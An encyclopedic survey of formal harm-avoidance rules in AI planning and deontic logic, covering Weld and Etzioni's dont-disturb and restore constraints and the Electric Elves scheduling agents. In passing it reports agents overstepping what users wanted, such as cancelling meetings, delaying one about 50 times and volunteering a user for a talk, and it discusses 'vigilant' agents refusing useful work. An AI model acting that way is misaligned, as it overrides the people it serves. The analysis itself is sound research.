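# Formal harm-avoidance rules in AI planning and deontic logic

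## Background: world models, plans and the language of obligation

A formal harm-avoidance rule is a prohibition or a duty, such as "do not delete a file that has no backup", written precisely enough for a program to check a proposed action against it. Researchers have worked on such rules since the 1990s, mostly in two fields. In AI planning, where programs work out sequences of actions in advance, they write the rules as conditions that every plan must meet. In deontic logic, the branch of logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, they write formulas about what an agent ought to do and derive from them which actions are permissible. In both fields, an agent is anything that selects and carries out actions, whether a robot or software.

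Both fields borrowed their standard example from fiction. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov formulated the Three Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and published them in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to follow people's orders unless an order would break the First Law. The Third Law requires it to keep itself from being destroyed, provided that this breaks neither of the other two laws.

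A program can apply Asimov's First Law only if someone supplies what the law's wording leaves out. The program needs a model of what actions do. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Without some representation of what oil does to traffic, the robot can't apply a rule about injury to this case. The program also needs a test for harm. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) examined the stories as thought experiments in design, and he cites a mind-reading robot that counts hurt feelings as injury and so tells people what they want to hear. The program needs a policy for conflicts as well, since in another story a robot can save a girl from a tractor only by snatching her up so hard that it knocks the breath out of her.

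Translating the laws into symbols does not fill these gaps. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) sketched the sort of formula the First Law would require: for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p is not the case. The formula is exact about robots, humans and obligation, but it leaves "injurious" undefined. They also argued that nobody could simply feed the laws to a robot, because machines could not work directly with natural language. That reason is now out of date, but even a machine that reads English fluently still needs a definition of "injurious".

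### Classical planning

The usual model of actions comes from classical planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The planner is given a complete and correct model in which only the agent changes the world. STRIPS, an early and influential planner, searches for a sequence of operators that leads from an initial world model to one in which it can prove a goal formula (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

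Weld and Etzioni describe a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and which does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. Suppose the disk holds one large document, paper.tex. Planners use the term "fluents" for facts that actions can make true or false. Three matter here: whether the document is on disk, whether it is on tape, and whether disk use is below 90 per cent. At the start, the document is on disk but not on tape, and the disk is too full. The agent has two actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

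| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy paper.tex to tape | paper.tex is on disk | paper.tex is on tape |
| Delete paper.tex | paper.tex is on disk | paper.tex is not on disk; disk use is below 90 per cent |

The goal is "disk use is below 90 per cent". A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is performed. Deleting the document is a plan, and so is copying it to tape and then deleting it. Deleting it first and then copying it is not a plan, because the document is no longer on disk to copy. The two valid plans satisfy the goal equally well, because the goal does not mention the document, and a search that tries short plans first will return the one that destroys it. To exclude that plan, someone has to add a condition, such as that the document must always be on disk or on tape. This condition is easy to check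 here only because the model contains a fluent for the tape. Without that fluent, the model would represent both plans as ending in the same state.

Weld and Etzioni list the assumptions behind this picture. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, it is the sole cause of change, and each of its actions is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects. Under these assumptions, a program can compute the exact state of the world after every step and check a plan for harm by testing each state. If an assumption fails, a plan that passes this check can still do harm. If the agent's record wrongly lists the document as already on tape, deleting the document destroys the only copy. If the tape drive sometimes writes garbage, "copy, then delete" will sometimes leave no usable copy. If the user edits the document between the two steps, the tape holds an old version.

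### The frame and ramification problems

The table above assumes that an action changes only what its effects mention. Ordinary logic does not make this assumption. The statement "after copying, the document is on tape" does not imply that the document is still on disk, so a theorem prover with only that statement cannot show that the agent may go on to delete it. The frame problem is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an agent that paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. Given only the effects of painting and moving, one can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, since moving it might have changed its colour. Adding a "frame axiom" for each pair of action and unaffected property ("moving an object does not change its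 colour") would solve this, but M actions and N properties would require almost M times N axioms. A modest domain of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

Researchers wanted to replace the list with a single default assumption that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it did. Classical logic cannot express this, because a default must give way to exceptions and a new classical premise never removes an old conclusion. They therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Early versions failed on a simple case called the Yale shooting problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes in detail. A turkey named Fred is alive and a pistol is unloaded. Someone loads the pistol, waits, and shoots. Fred should be dead, but the axioms also allow the pistol to come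 unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survives. The first outcome requires an exception to the default for Fred and the second requires one for the pistol, so the default alone gives no reason to prefer either. A program that reasons this way cannot prove that the plan is lethal, so a safety check that relies on such a proof would let the plan through. Later formalisms handle the case, for example by ruling out changes that have no cause, and the encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as now "more-or-less solved".

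The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, which are closer to what people usually mean by harm. When someone walks into a room, their shirt enters too, although nobody would list that among the effects of walking. Some indirect effects depend on the circumstances. A suitcase with two locks is open exactly when both locks are open, so releasing the left lock opens the suitcase only if the right one is already open.

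Adding general laws to the model is not enough for the program to derive such effects correctly, because the laws combine badly with the default assumption that nothing changes. Suppose the law is that the engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, and someone turns on the ignition in a car with a good battery. If the program assumes that the battery stays as it was, it concludes that the engine starts. If it instead assumes that the engine stays off, it concludes that the battery has died. The program needs a reason to predict the first outcome, and the solutions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provide one by representing what causes what.

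Weld and Etzioni avoided the difficulty by excluding general laws from the model. Each action description must list every fact that the action affects, including facts that follow from others. For example, the description of moving block A off block B must state both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. This keeps prediction simple, but whoever writes the descriptions must identify every effect. If the description of "delete" omits the effect on another program that reads the file, a plan that breaks that program will pass every check.

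### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A planner can treat a rule as a filter and never run a plan that breaks it. People can break moral and legal rules, but the obligations still hold. Deontic logic represents obligations of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Mally made a first attempt at a symbolic system in 1926, and von Wright's 1951 work established the subject as a branch of modern logic.

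The usual approach takes obligation as basic and defines the other notions from it. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬*p* for "not *p*". Then:

- *p* is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: ¬O¬*p*.

If it is obligatory that a backup exist, it is forbidden that none exist. If there is no obligation to keep disk use at or above 90 per cent, bringing it below 90 per cent is permitted. One could equally start from permission or prohibition and define obligation. On these definitions, permission is just the absence of a prohibition. But a program that has failed to find a rule against an action may not treat the action as permitted on that basis, since the search may have stopped early. Bringsjord and colleagues asked instead that a robot act only on a proof that the action is permissible.

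The definitions copy those that logicians use for necessity and possibility, where something is possible if it is not necessarily false. The analogy fails in one respect, because something obligatory may not happen, whereas whatever is necessary is true.

Deontic logicians traditionally also hold that every proposition is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional, where "optional" means that neither it nor its opposite is obligatory. Given the definitions, this amounts to assuming that obligations never conflict, that is, that O*p* and O¬*p* are never both true. Suppose an agent is under orders to free disk space by midnight, but has a standing duty to keep every file and no working tape drive. This seems to be a clear counterexample.

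### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The First Law combines a prohibition on causing an outcome ("may not injure") with a duty to prevent that outcome, whatever its source ("or, through inaction, allow"). Classical planning assumes that the agent is the only cause of change, so nothing gets worse if the agent does nothing. This nearly removes the difference between the two rules, since the duty to prevent harm becomes only a duty to repair harm that was there at the start.

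Once other people can act, the duty to prevent harm becomes very demanding. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" when it prevents a human from harming herself, and they give a prompt to confirm the deletion of all a user's files as a primitive example. They expect users to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying, and warn that it might refuse useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it could avert. The formula of Bringsjord and colleagues imposes this demanding duty in full, because it obliges the agent to see to it that an injury does not occur, which is a stronger obligation than not inflicting one.

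Philosophers find it hard to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Whether the agent moved does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, which looks like doing harm by inaction, and a benefactor who lets a child starve by telephoning to cancel a payment, which looks like allowing harm by action. Philosophers dispute both classifications. Causation does not settle the question either, because on the common view a cause is something without which the result would not have happened, so an owner who lets houseplants die by never watering them also causes their death.

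A proposal that is easier to program counts an agent as doing harm if the harm would not have occurred in the agent's absence, and as merely allowing it otherwise. This correctly classes holding someone's head under water as doing harm and failing to rescue a drowning swimmer as allowing it. In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if Franz stays at home. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is plainly wrong. This flaw would also matter in software, because if two agents are both about to delete a file, the test classes whichever one deletes it as having only allowed the loss.

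### Complexity terms

Even a well-defined check may be too slow to use, because the number of possible states doubles with each added fluent. The disk example has three fluents and therefore 8 states, but a model with 50 fluents has more than a thousand trillion. Three terms describe how hard a question is in general.

- An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.
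- **PSPACE** is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can settle with an amount of memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes.
- A yes-or-no question is **undecidable** if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

### Chronology

In 1994 Weld and Etzioni published a planning paper, subtitled "a call to arms", that introduced two kinds of constraint on plans. One forbids the agent to cause certain changes, and the other requires it to tidy up afterwards. Deontic logic became better suited to robots in 2001, when Horty, and separately Belnap, Perloff and Xu, published accounts built around agents and their actions instead of impersonal states of affairs. Murakami supplied axioms for Horty's system in 2004, and Arkoudas and Bringsjord reported an implementation in 2005. In May 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello presented the general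 method, using two imaginary hospital robots as the example. They named three open challenges: humans who break their own obligations, the speed of proof, and situations for which nobody can write down an ethical code. Researchers have since extended the planning work to agents that learn and cannot predict outcomes exactly. Logicians have developed systems in which a stronger rule overrides a weaker one, and more recently researchers have tried to define harm in terms of cause and effect.

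## Constraints on plans: dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint for every file on a machine. In the disk example, one instance of it protected the document by requiring that paper.tex always be on disk or on tape. They arrived at the constraint by asking four questions: how to formalize "harm", how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation, what the agent should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself.

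Weld and Etzioni deliberately leave the definition of harm to the user. They provide two forms of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, and the user specifies the conditions that matter, such as the existence of a backup. To keep the computation manageable, they adapt a check that planners already performed. When conflicts arise, dont-disturb constraints override the agent's goals, which override restore constraints. They only sketch an approach to protecting humans from themselves.

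### The alternatives they rejected

A more obvious design would give the agent a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world from better to worse. Weld and Etzioni accept that a utility function can express more than their constraints can, but object to the computation it requires. A planner with a goal can stop at the first plan that works, whereas a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine every plan. They preferred an agent that settles for any plan that achieves the goal and breaks no constraint. Their objection is to maximizing, since a planner could also use a utility function and stop at the first plan whose outcome scores above some threshold.

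An agent could instead prove that each action is harmless before taking it, using a temporal logic, which can express what holds at different times. Weld and Etzioni called this approach elegant but intractable. They also judged the planners then available that accepted goals about periods of time too inefficient for their needs. Bringsjord and colleagues later built their own method on proof and listed its speed among their open problems.

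Other researchers were building reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings without planning ahead. A designer might make such an agent safe by engineering its responses carefully, but would have to repeat the work for every goal and again for every user with a different notion of harm. With a planner that accepts constraints, a new user only has to supply a new list of constraints.

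### What dont-disturb requires

A dont-disturb constraint takes one logical sentence, C, as its content. The backup rule is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

where ∨ means "or", f stands for anything at all, and isa(f, file) means that f exists as a file on disk. Let W₀ be the description of the world when the agent receives its order, and let W₁ to Wₙ be the descriptions after each of the n actions in a sequence. Write Cθ for an instance of C, which is what results from putting the names of particular objects in place of the variables, and write ⊨ for "implies". The sequence satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

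if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The dont-disturb constraint requires every instance of C that is true at the start to still be true after each action. (As printed, the definition also ranges over "all sentences C", which would forbid every change. The examples make sense only if C is the sentence given in the constraint.) If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every possible order must satisfy the constraint. Because the constraint also applies to intermediate states, an agent under dont-disturb(isa(f, file)) may not delete a file even if it later recreates it.

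A dont-disturb constraint on C differs from a requirement that C be true. In Weld and Etzioni's example, C is the condition that all of Gore's files are private, but one of them, .plan, is readable by everyone when the agent starts. If the rule required all the files to be private throughout, the agent would violate it before doing anything. Under dont-disturb, the agent must not expose any file that is private at the start, but it does not have to hide .plan.

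A simpler marker had already appeared in the planning language of Rodney, a working agent that issued commands to a UNIX computer. *Building Softbots for UNIX (Preliminary Report)* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes how a user could label a condition "hands-off" to prohibit the plan from changing it. In the paper's example, a hands-off condition stops Rodney from deleting any file. The language also distinguished finding something out from making it true. Without that distinction, an agent told to find the file named core-dump could succeed by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and would then destroy the paper if its next order was to delete core-dump. Dont-disturb mainly improves on hands-off by letting users express more precise conditions. A hands-off condition on files rules out all deletions, while the "or" in the backup rule lets the agent delete files that are safely on tape.

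### Why these constraints never contradict one another

If one user requires that a door be open and another requires that it be closed, no plan can comply with both. In a long list of requirements, such a contradiction may go unnoticed. The requirements are consistent only if some possible world makes all of them true. Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can determine this in every case for requirements written in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". With a fixed, finite set of objects, as in the disk example, the question becomes decidable, though every known method can take exponential time.

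An agent can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, so the question does not arise for them. In the empty plan n is zero, so there is no later state Wⱼ in which an instance of C could have become false, and the definition holds trivially for every C. For example, given dont-disturb(the door is open) and dont-disturb(the door is closed), whichever sentence is true at the start must stay true, and the other constraint has no effect. Together they require the agent to leave the door as it is.

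The guarantee covers only the constraints. If the agent is then told to open the closed door, no plan both achieves the goal and satisfies the constraints. A user who adds enough constraints can leave the agent unable to do anything useful. The argument also relies on the classical assumption that only the agent changes the world. If a user deletes her only copy of a document while the agent is waiting, an instance of C that was true in W₀ is false in W₁, so under the literal definition, the agent has violated the constraint even though it did nothing.

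### The violation test and the four repairs

Weld and Etzioni had in mind planners that work backwards from the goal. Such a planner picks an action that achieves the goal, then looks for further actions to achieve that action's preconditions. It already checks whether each new action would undo something that the rest of the plan relies on. Weld and Etzioni extend this check to harm by having the planner compare each of an action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint before adding the action.

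A function named violation makes the comparison. It takes a constraint written as clauses joined by "and", each made up of facts or negated facts joined by "or". When the effect negates one member of a clause, the function returns the condition that all the other members are false, because the clause fails only in that case. For example, if the effect is ¬P and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q. If the effect negates nothing in the constraint, the function returns "false", meaning no conflict is possible. If it negates the only member of a clause, the function returns "true", meaning the effect always breaks the constraint.

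In the disk example, the planner starts from the goal "disk use is below 90 per cent" and considers deleting paper.tex. One effect of the deletion is that paper.tex is no longer on disk. Given this effect and the backup rule, violation returns "paper.tex is not on tape", the condition under which the deletion would do harm. The planner then has four possible repairs.

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the planner may add the action as it is. This lets an agent delete a scratch file that it created itself, because the scratch file was not on disk at the start. It does not help with paper.tex, which was.
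- Confront: some actions have an effect only under a certain condition. Emptying a temporary folder, for instance, deletes paper.tex only if paper.tex is in that folder. The planner may add such an action if it also takes on the subgoal of making the condition false beforehand, here by moving the document elsewhere. The plain deletion of paper.tex has no condition to remove.
- Evade: the planner may add the action if it ensures that the circumstance returned by violation will not obtain afterwards. Here, paper.tex must be on tape once the deletion is done. Deletion leaves the tape as it was, so the document must be on tape beforehand, and this becomes a new subgoal. Copying achieves it.
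- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Evasion therefore produces the plan "copy, then delete". On a machine without a tape drive, evasion would fail and the planner would have to refuse the deletion. If nothing else in the model freed space, the agent would decline the order.

The test is fast. Each call to violation takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts that the action's effects mention and c is the number of facts in the constraint's clauses. Deletion has two effects and the backup rule has two members, so four comparisons are enough. The repairs take little more time. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition, and refusing takes constant time. Evading takes as long as working out what must hold before the action.

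These figures are for one action and one constraint. Finding a whole plan is still as hard as planning in general. Refusals can shorten the search by cutting off branches, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever, in which case the user receives neither a plan nor a refusal.

The planner sometimes has to run the violation test before it has decided which file to delete, so the test may flag a danger that the eventual choice would have avoided. The plans are still safe, but the planner may miss acceptable ones. Weld and Etzioni believe that a test without this fault would take exponential time in the worst case.

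### Where the definition and the test disagree

The formal definition and the planner's test give the same result for the disk example but different results for slight variations of it, as the following cases show.

| Constraint C | At the start | Plan | Verdict of the definition | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper.tex is on disk and on tape | It is on disk only | Delete it | Allowed | Refused |
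| P and not P | P is true | Make P false | Allowed | Refused |
| paper.tex is on disk or on tape | It is on disk only | Copy it, delete it, wipe the tape | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Gore's .plan file is private | It is readable | Make it private, then readable again | Allowed | Allowed |

Someone who writes "on disk and on tape" presumably wants more protection than "on disk or on tape" would give, but under the definition they may get none. If there is no copy on tape, the conjunction is false at the start, so the agent may delete the only copy, which is on disk. In general, if C is "A and B" and A is false at the start, the definition does not protect B. The test does, because it checks the constraint clause by clause. "On disk" is a clause with a single member, and the deletion negates it, so the planner has to refuse.

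The definition also treats "every" and "and" inconsistently. A rule that every file be private divides into one instance per file, so a single readable file does not remove protection from the others. The sentence "file a is private and file b is private" does not divide, even though it means the same thing on a disk that holds only those two files.

Weld and Etzioni discuss the constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and". They offer it as proof that even a contradiction is harmless as the content of a constraint, and they claim that it forbids the agent to change whether P holds of any object. This claim is correct for the test, where P and ¬P are separate clauses and the planner can disavow only effects that match the initial state. But it is wrong under the definition, by which the constraint forbids nothing, because no initial state makes a contradiction true.

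The third row is more worrying because the test allows a plan that does the harm the constraint was written to prevent. Suppose the agent must reduce disk use and leave the tape blank, as it was at the start. It copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it from the disk, which the test permits because a copy exists. It then considers wiping the tape. The function violation correctly returns "paper.tex is not on disk" as the circumstance in which wiping would do harm. But the effect of wiping, that paper.tex is not on tape, was true at the start, so the rule for disavowing, read literally, lets the planner add the action without further checks. Wiping the tape then destroys the only remaining copy.

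A single change to the test would remove all three disagreements. The planner should disavow a danger only when the relevant instance of C, taken as a whole, was false at the start, regardless of the individual effect's status. Weld and Etzioni already use this condition in their procedure for restore constraints. Their remark about "P and not P" would then be false, but a user could still freeze P by writing dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) as two constraints, and could protect the disk copy and the tape copy separately in the same way.

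One could instead rewrite the definition to match the test's treatment of "and", protecting each clause separately. But suppose C is "the encrypted archive exists and its key exists". If the key is already lost, the archive is useless, and a user may well want the agent to be free to delete it. The current definition allows this, but a clause-by-clause definition would not. It would also make what a constraint protects depend on its wording. For example, "P and not P" and "Q and not Q" are logically equivalent, but they would protect different facts.

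The definition and the test agree on Gore's .plan file, but their result is doubtful because both use the state of the world when the agent received its order as their reference point. If Gore notices that the file is readable and makes it private while the agent is at work, the agent is allowed to make it readable again. A document that a user creates after the start is also unprotected, because it was neither on disk nor on tape at the start. Neither case can arise in classical planning, where only the agent acts, but both would be common on a shared computer. Protection would begin only with the next order, when the agent takes a new initial state as its reference point.

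Weld and Etzioni also paraphrase the constraint as a rule that no action may make C false, and this paraphrase would cover both cases. To express it formally, one would compare each state with the one just before it:

if Wⱼ₋₁ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

Any plan that satisfies this stricter version also satisfies the published one, because a condition that is true at the start and never lost from one step to the next is true throughout. The empty plan still satisfies every such constraint, so the constraints remain consistent. But the agent could no longer delete its own scratch files without first copying them to tape, because creating a scratch file makes the backup condition true of it. To protect the user's new document without protecting the agent's scratch file, the model would have to record who created each file.

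### Restore constraints and the two-phase algorithm

Some conditions matter only once the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files to read them, and the user will not mind as long as the files end up compressed again. A dont-disturb constraint would forbid the search. Weld and Etzioni therefore add a weaker form, such as restore(compressed(f)), and call an agent that respects these constraints "tidy". If G is the goal, a sequence of n actions satisfies restore(C) when, for every θ,

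if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then either Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Only the final state Wₙ counts, and the agent does not have to satisfy any condition that the goal contradicts. If the order is to uncompress a report, the report may stay uncompressed. As with dont-disturb, the agent does not have to fix violations that existed when it started.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. In a second phase, it applies the violation function to each effect of the plan's actions and each restore constraint. Where it finds a conflict, it adds the instance of C as a cleanup goal if that instance was true at the start. When an action affects many objects, such as a command that uncompresses a whole folder, the planner adds one cleanup goal for each file that was compressed before. It then extends the plan to achieve these goals. If it runs out of ways to achieve one, it abandons that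 goal and goes on to the next.

Suppose the order is to print a compressed report. The first phase produces the plan "uncompress, print". In the second phase, the planner finds that uncompressing conflicts with restore(compressed(f)) and that the report was compressed at the start. It adds the goal of having the report compressed and achieves it by adding "compress" to the end of the plan.

Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner has to check the cleanup actions too. Wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can add a step to sweep the floor afterward or a step to catch the crumbs before they land.

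The algorithm can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose the agent can read a compressed file either by expanding it on disk or by opening it in a viewer without changing it, and the machine has no program for compressing files. If the first phase chooses expansion, the second phase cannot undo it, so the planner abandons the cleanup goal and leaves the file uncompressed. The planner could revise the first phase's choices, but in the worst case it would then search through every possible way of achieving the goal.

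Weld and Etzioni report that this failure did not occur in the cases they investigated, and they give two reasons. First, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have added undo commands and dishwashers. Second, they conjecture that a planner can usually achieve the cleanup goals in any order without undoing one to achieve another. If both hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of cleanup goals, and so to the length of the original plan. But if a cleanup goal is impossible to achieve, the planner may search forever.

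This evidence is thin. Weld and Etzioni give no counts or running times, and the cases cannot have been trials of a finished system. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (July 1994) described the Internet Softbot, a working agent that planned and carried out tasks such as finding and sending documents, but acknowledged that their ideas on its safety were preliminary and unimplemented. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) still listed safety systems for such agents among the most pressing research problems. They also said that the Softbot rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed a reboot. This would matter for restore constraints, because they require the agent to clean up only at the end of a plan, and an agent that stops halfway leaves its changes in place.

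### The ranking of constraints and goals

Dont-disturb constraints override goals, and goals override restore constraints. An agent must therefore refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to free it is to destroy documents without backups, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni follow Asimov in ranking safety above orders. They rank tidiness below orders because they treat it as a background wish, which a direct order overrides.

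The formal definition of restore captures only part of this ranking. It makes an exception when the goal logically contradicts the condition, as in an order to uncompress the report, but not when the goal does not mention compression and every plan that achieves it leaves the report uncompressed. In that second case, no plan for the goal satisfies the constraint. The algorithm still accepts a plan, because it drops a cleanup goal that it cannot achieve. An independent checker that applied the definition to the finished plan would reject it, even though the planner was designed to accept such plans.

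A strict priority order makes conflicts easy to resolve, but it doesn't account for degrees of harm or urgency. Under the backup rule, the agent must refuse any command that requires deleting a file nobody has copied to tape, even if the file is a worthless log and the command is urgent. The user can prevent this only by foreseeing it and writing an exception into the constraint. Weld and Etzioni recognized this limitation but left open whether an agent could weigh such harms against each other without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory that they had set aside.

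Setting a new reference point at each order also weakens restore, the lowest-ranked constraint. If a goal forces the agent to leave a file uncompressed, the file is already uncompressed in the initial state for the next order. The restore constraint then no longer covers the file, so the agent never has to compress it, even if it gains the means to do so a minute later.

### Thrift and vigilance

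An agent may have to use up resources that cannot be restored, and it is hard to say how much it should be allowed to use. Weld and Etzioni count squandering as a form of harm and propose a third kind of constraint, min-consume, for valuable resources. An agent that respects it is "thrifty", meaning that it achieves its goals using as little of the resource as possible. They do not give a definition or an algorithm for min-consume. They observe that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the thriftiest, and they rejected utility functions because of the same computational burden. A fixed limit, such as "use no more than ten sheets of paper", would avoid that search, but somebody would have to choose the number for each task.

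The constraints so far restrict only the agent's own actions. Weld and Etzioni suggest covering the second half of Asimov's First Law, the duty not to allow harm through inaction, by giving dont-disturb and restore an extra argument that names whose actions they apply to. With "self", the constraints mean the same as before. With "Sam", the agent also tries to stop Sam from breaking a dont-disturb constraint and cleans up after him. With "everyone", it does the same for all other agents.

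They raise three objections to their own suggestion. The agent would annoy users, it might neglect useful work to look for dangers, and it has no representation of what other people are trying to achieve, so its tidying may directly undo their work. It also cannot tell when a person has finished, so it might recompress files that Sam is still reading.

Requiring vigilance would also remove the scheme's guarantee of consistency. Suppose Sam and Ann are each about to delete a different document that has no backup, and the agent has time to stop only one of them. If the constraint requires the agent to succeed in preventing every violation, no plan satisfies it. Doing nothing satisfies any set of constraints on the agent's own actions, but here it fails to protect either document.

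## Safety constraints when outcomes are uncertain and agents learn

A dont-disturb constraint requires C to stay true after every action, which assumes that each action leads to a single predictable state. Suppose the tape drive writes garbage once in a thousand times. The plan "copy, then delete" then preserves paper.tex in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the definition doesn't determine whether the plan is allowed. One could read the constraint strictly, as forbidding any plan that could make C false, or leniently, as allowing any plan that will probably keep C true.

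*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) adopts the strict reading. Its subtitle, "A Response to the Call to Arms", refers to Weld and Etzioni. Pynadath and Tambe had a practical reason to respond, because the software agents their own research group used had cancelled the wrong meetings.

### What the office assistants got wrong

The agents belonged to Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute that helped a research group with its daily routine. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation, order meals and post the user's location on a web page. Friday often had poor information about where its user was or what the user intended, but constantly asking the user would have been a nuisance. The designers therefore had to decide when Friday should act alone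 and when it should hand the decision over, a problem known as adjustable autonomy.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe a first version that learned from its users. Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of each situation together with the action the user preferred, and from these it built a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A second tree determined whether to leave the decision to the user. When it did, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting too. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. In daily use the agents then made some memorable mistakes:

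- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalized from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced a choice.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

A rule applied to one action at a time would have allowed the 50 delays, since a five-minute delay does little harm by itself. The waiting is a more basic problem for Weld and Etzioni's scheme, because an agent can always satisfy dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, and Friday's inaction wasted the time of everyone in the room.

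### Markov decision processes

The researchers replaced the trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability Pr(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative if the action is penalized. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history, such as how often the agent has already delayed a meeting.

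A policy assigns an action to every state. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it always chooses best:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The value iteration algorithm starts with rough values and repeatedly updates them with this equation until they settle. In each state, the best policy takes the action that gives the maximum.

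Friday's MDP for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the designers divided time very finely. The states recorded, among other things, the time, the user's location and any reply from the user. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts or cancel it. The reward function penalized keeping people waiting, rescheduling and interrupting the user (more for a phone message than for a dialog box), and rewarded a meeting that the user attended. One resulting policy asks the user first, then waits in some situations, and may later delay the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The designers also gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty so that 50 delays could not happen again.

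### Constraints that users can state

Users still wanted some control over particular cases, but few could have expressed their wishes as rewards and probabilities. Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for selecting situations by features such as the time of the meeting. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answers when in the office could forbid Friday to do anything but ask there.

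These wishes became constraints of four types, each a condition on the policy that the agent follows from its initial state.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state s | The probability of ever reaching s is 0 |
| Forbidden action a in state s | The probability of ever reaching s and taking a there is 0 |
| Required state s | The probability of eventually reaching s is 1 |
| Required action a in state s | The probability of eventually reaching s and taking a there is 1 |

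Constraints that forbid actions in one state can also restrict actions in earlier states. Suppose one constraint forbids Friday to act alone in some state and another forbids it to ask or wait there. No action is left, so Friday can comply only by avoiding that state. Every action that might lead to it is therefore forbidden too, which may leave earlier states with no permitted actions. Pynadath and Tambe modified the standard MDP algorithms to find optimal policies that obey the constraints, and proved the modified algorithm correct.

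With this change, dont-disturb constraints are no longer guaranteed to be consistent. If the prohibition spreads back to the initial state, no policy satisfies them. A forbidden state is also forbidden regardless of the initial conditions, so a meeting already scheduled for noon violates the lunchtime rule before Friday has done anything. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem in their example of Gore's readable .plan file. Recording the meeting's original time in the state and forbidding only moves to noon could recover their version.

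It is realistic to require that the probability of breaking the lunchtime rule be exactly zero, because in Friday's model the meeting moves only when Friday moves it, and by a known amount. The same requirement would be unrealistic for "colleagues must never wait in an empty room", which depends on where the user is and when she will arrive. Chance affects required states just as much. For example, no policy can guarantee that a user will eventually reply.

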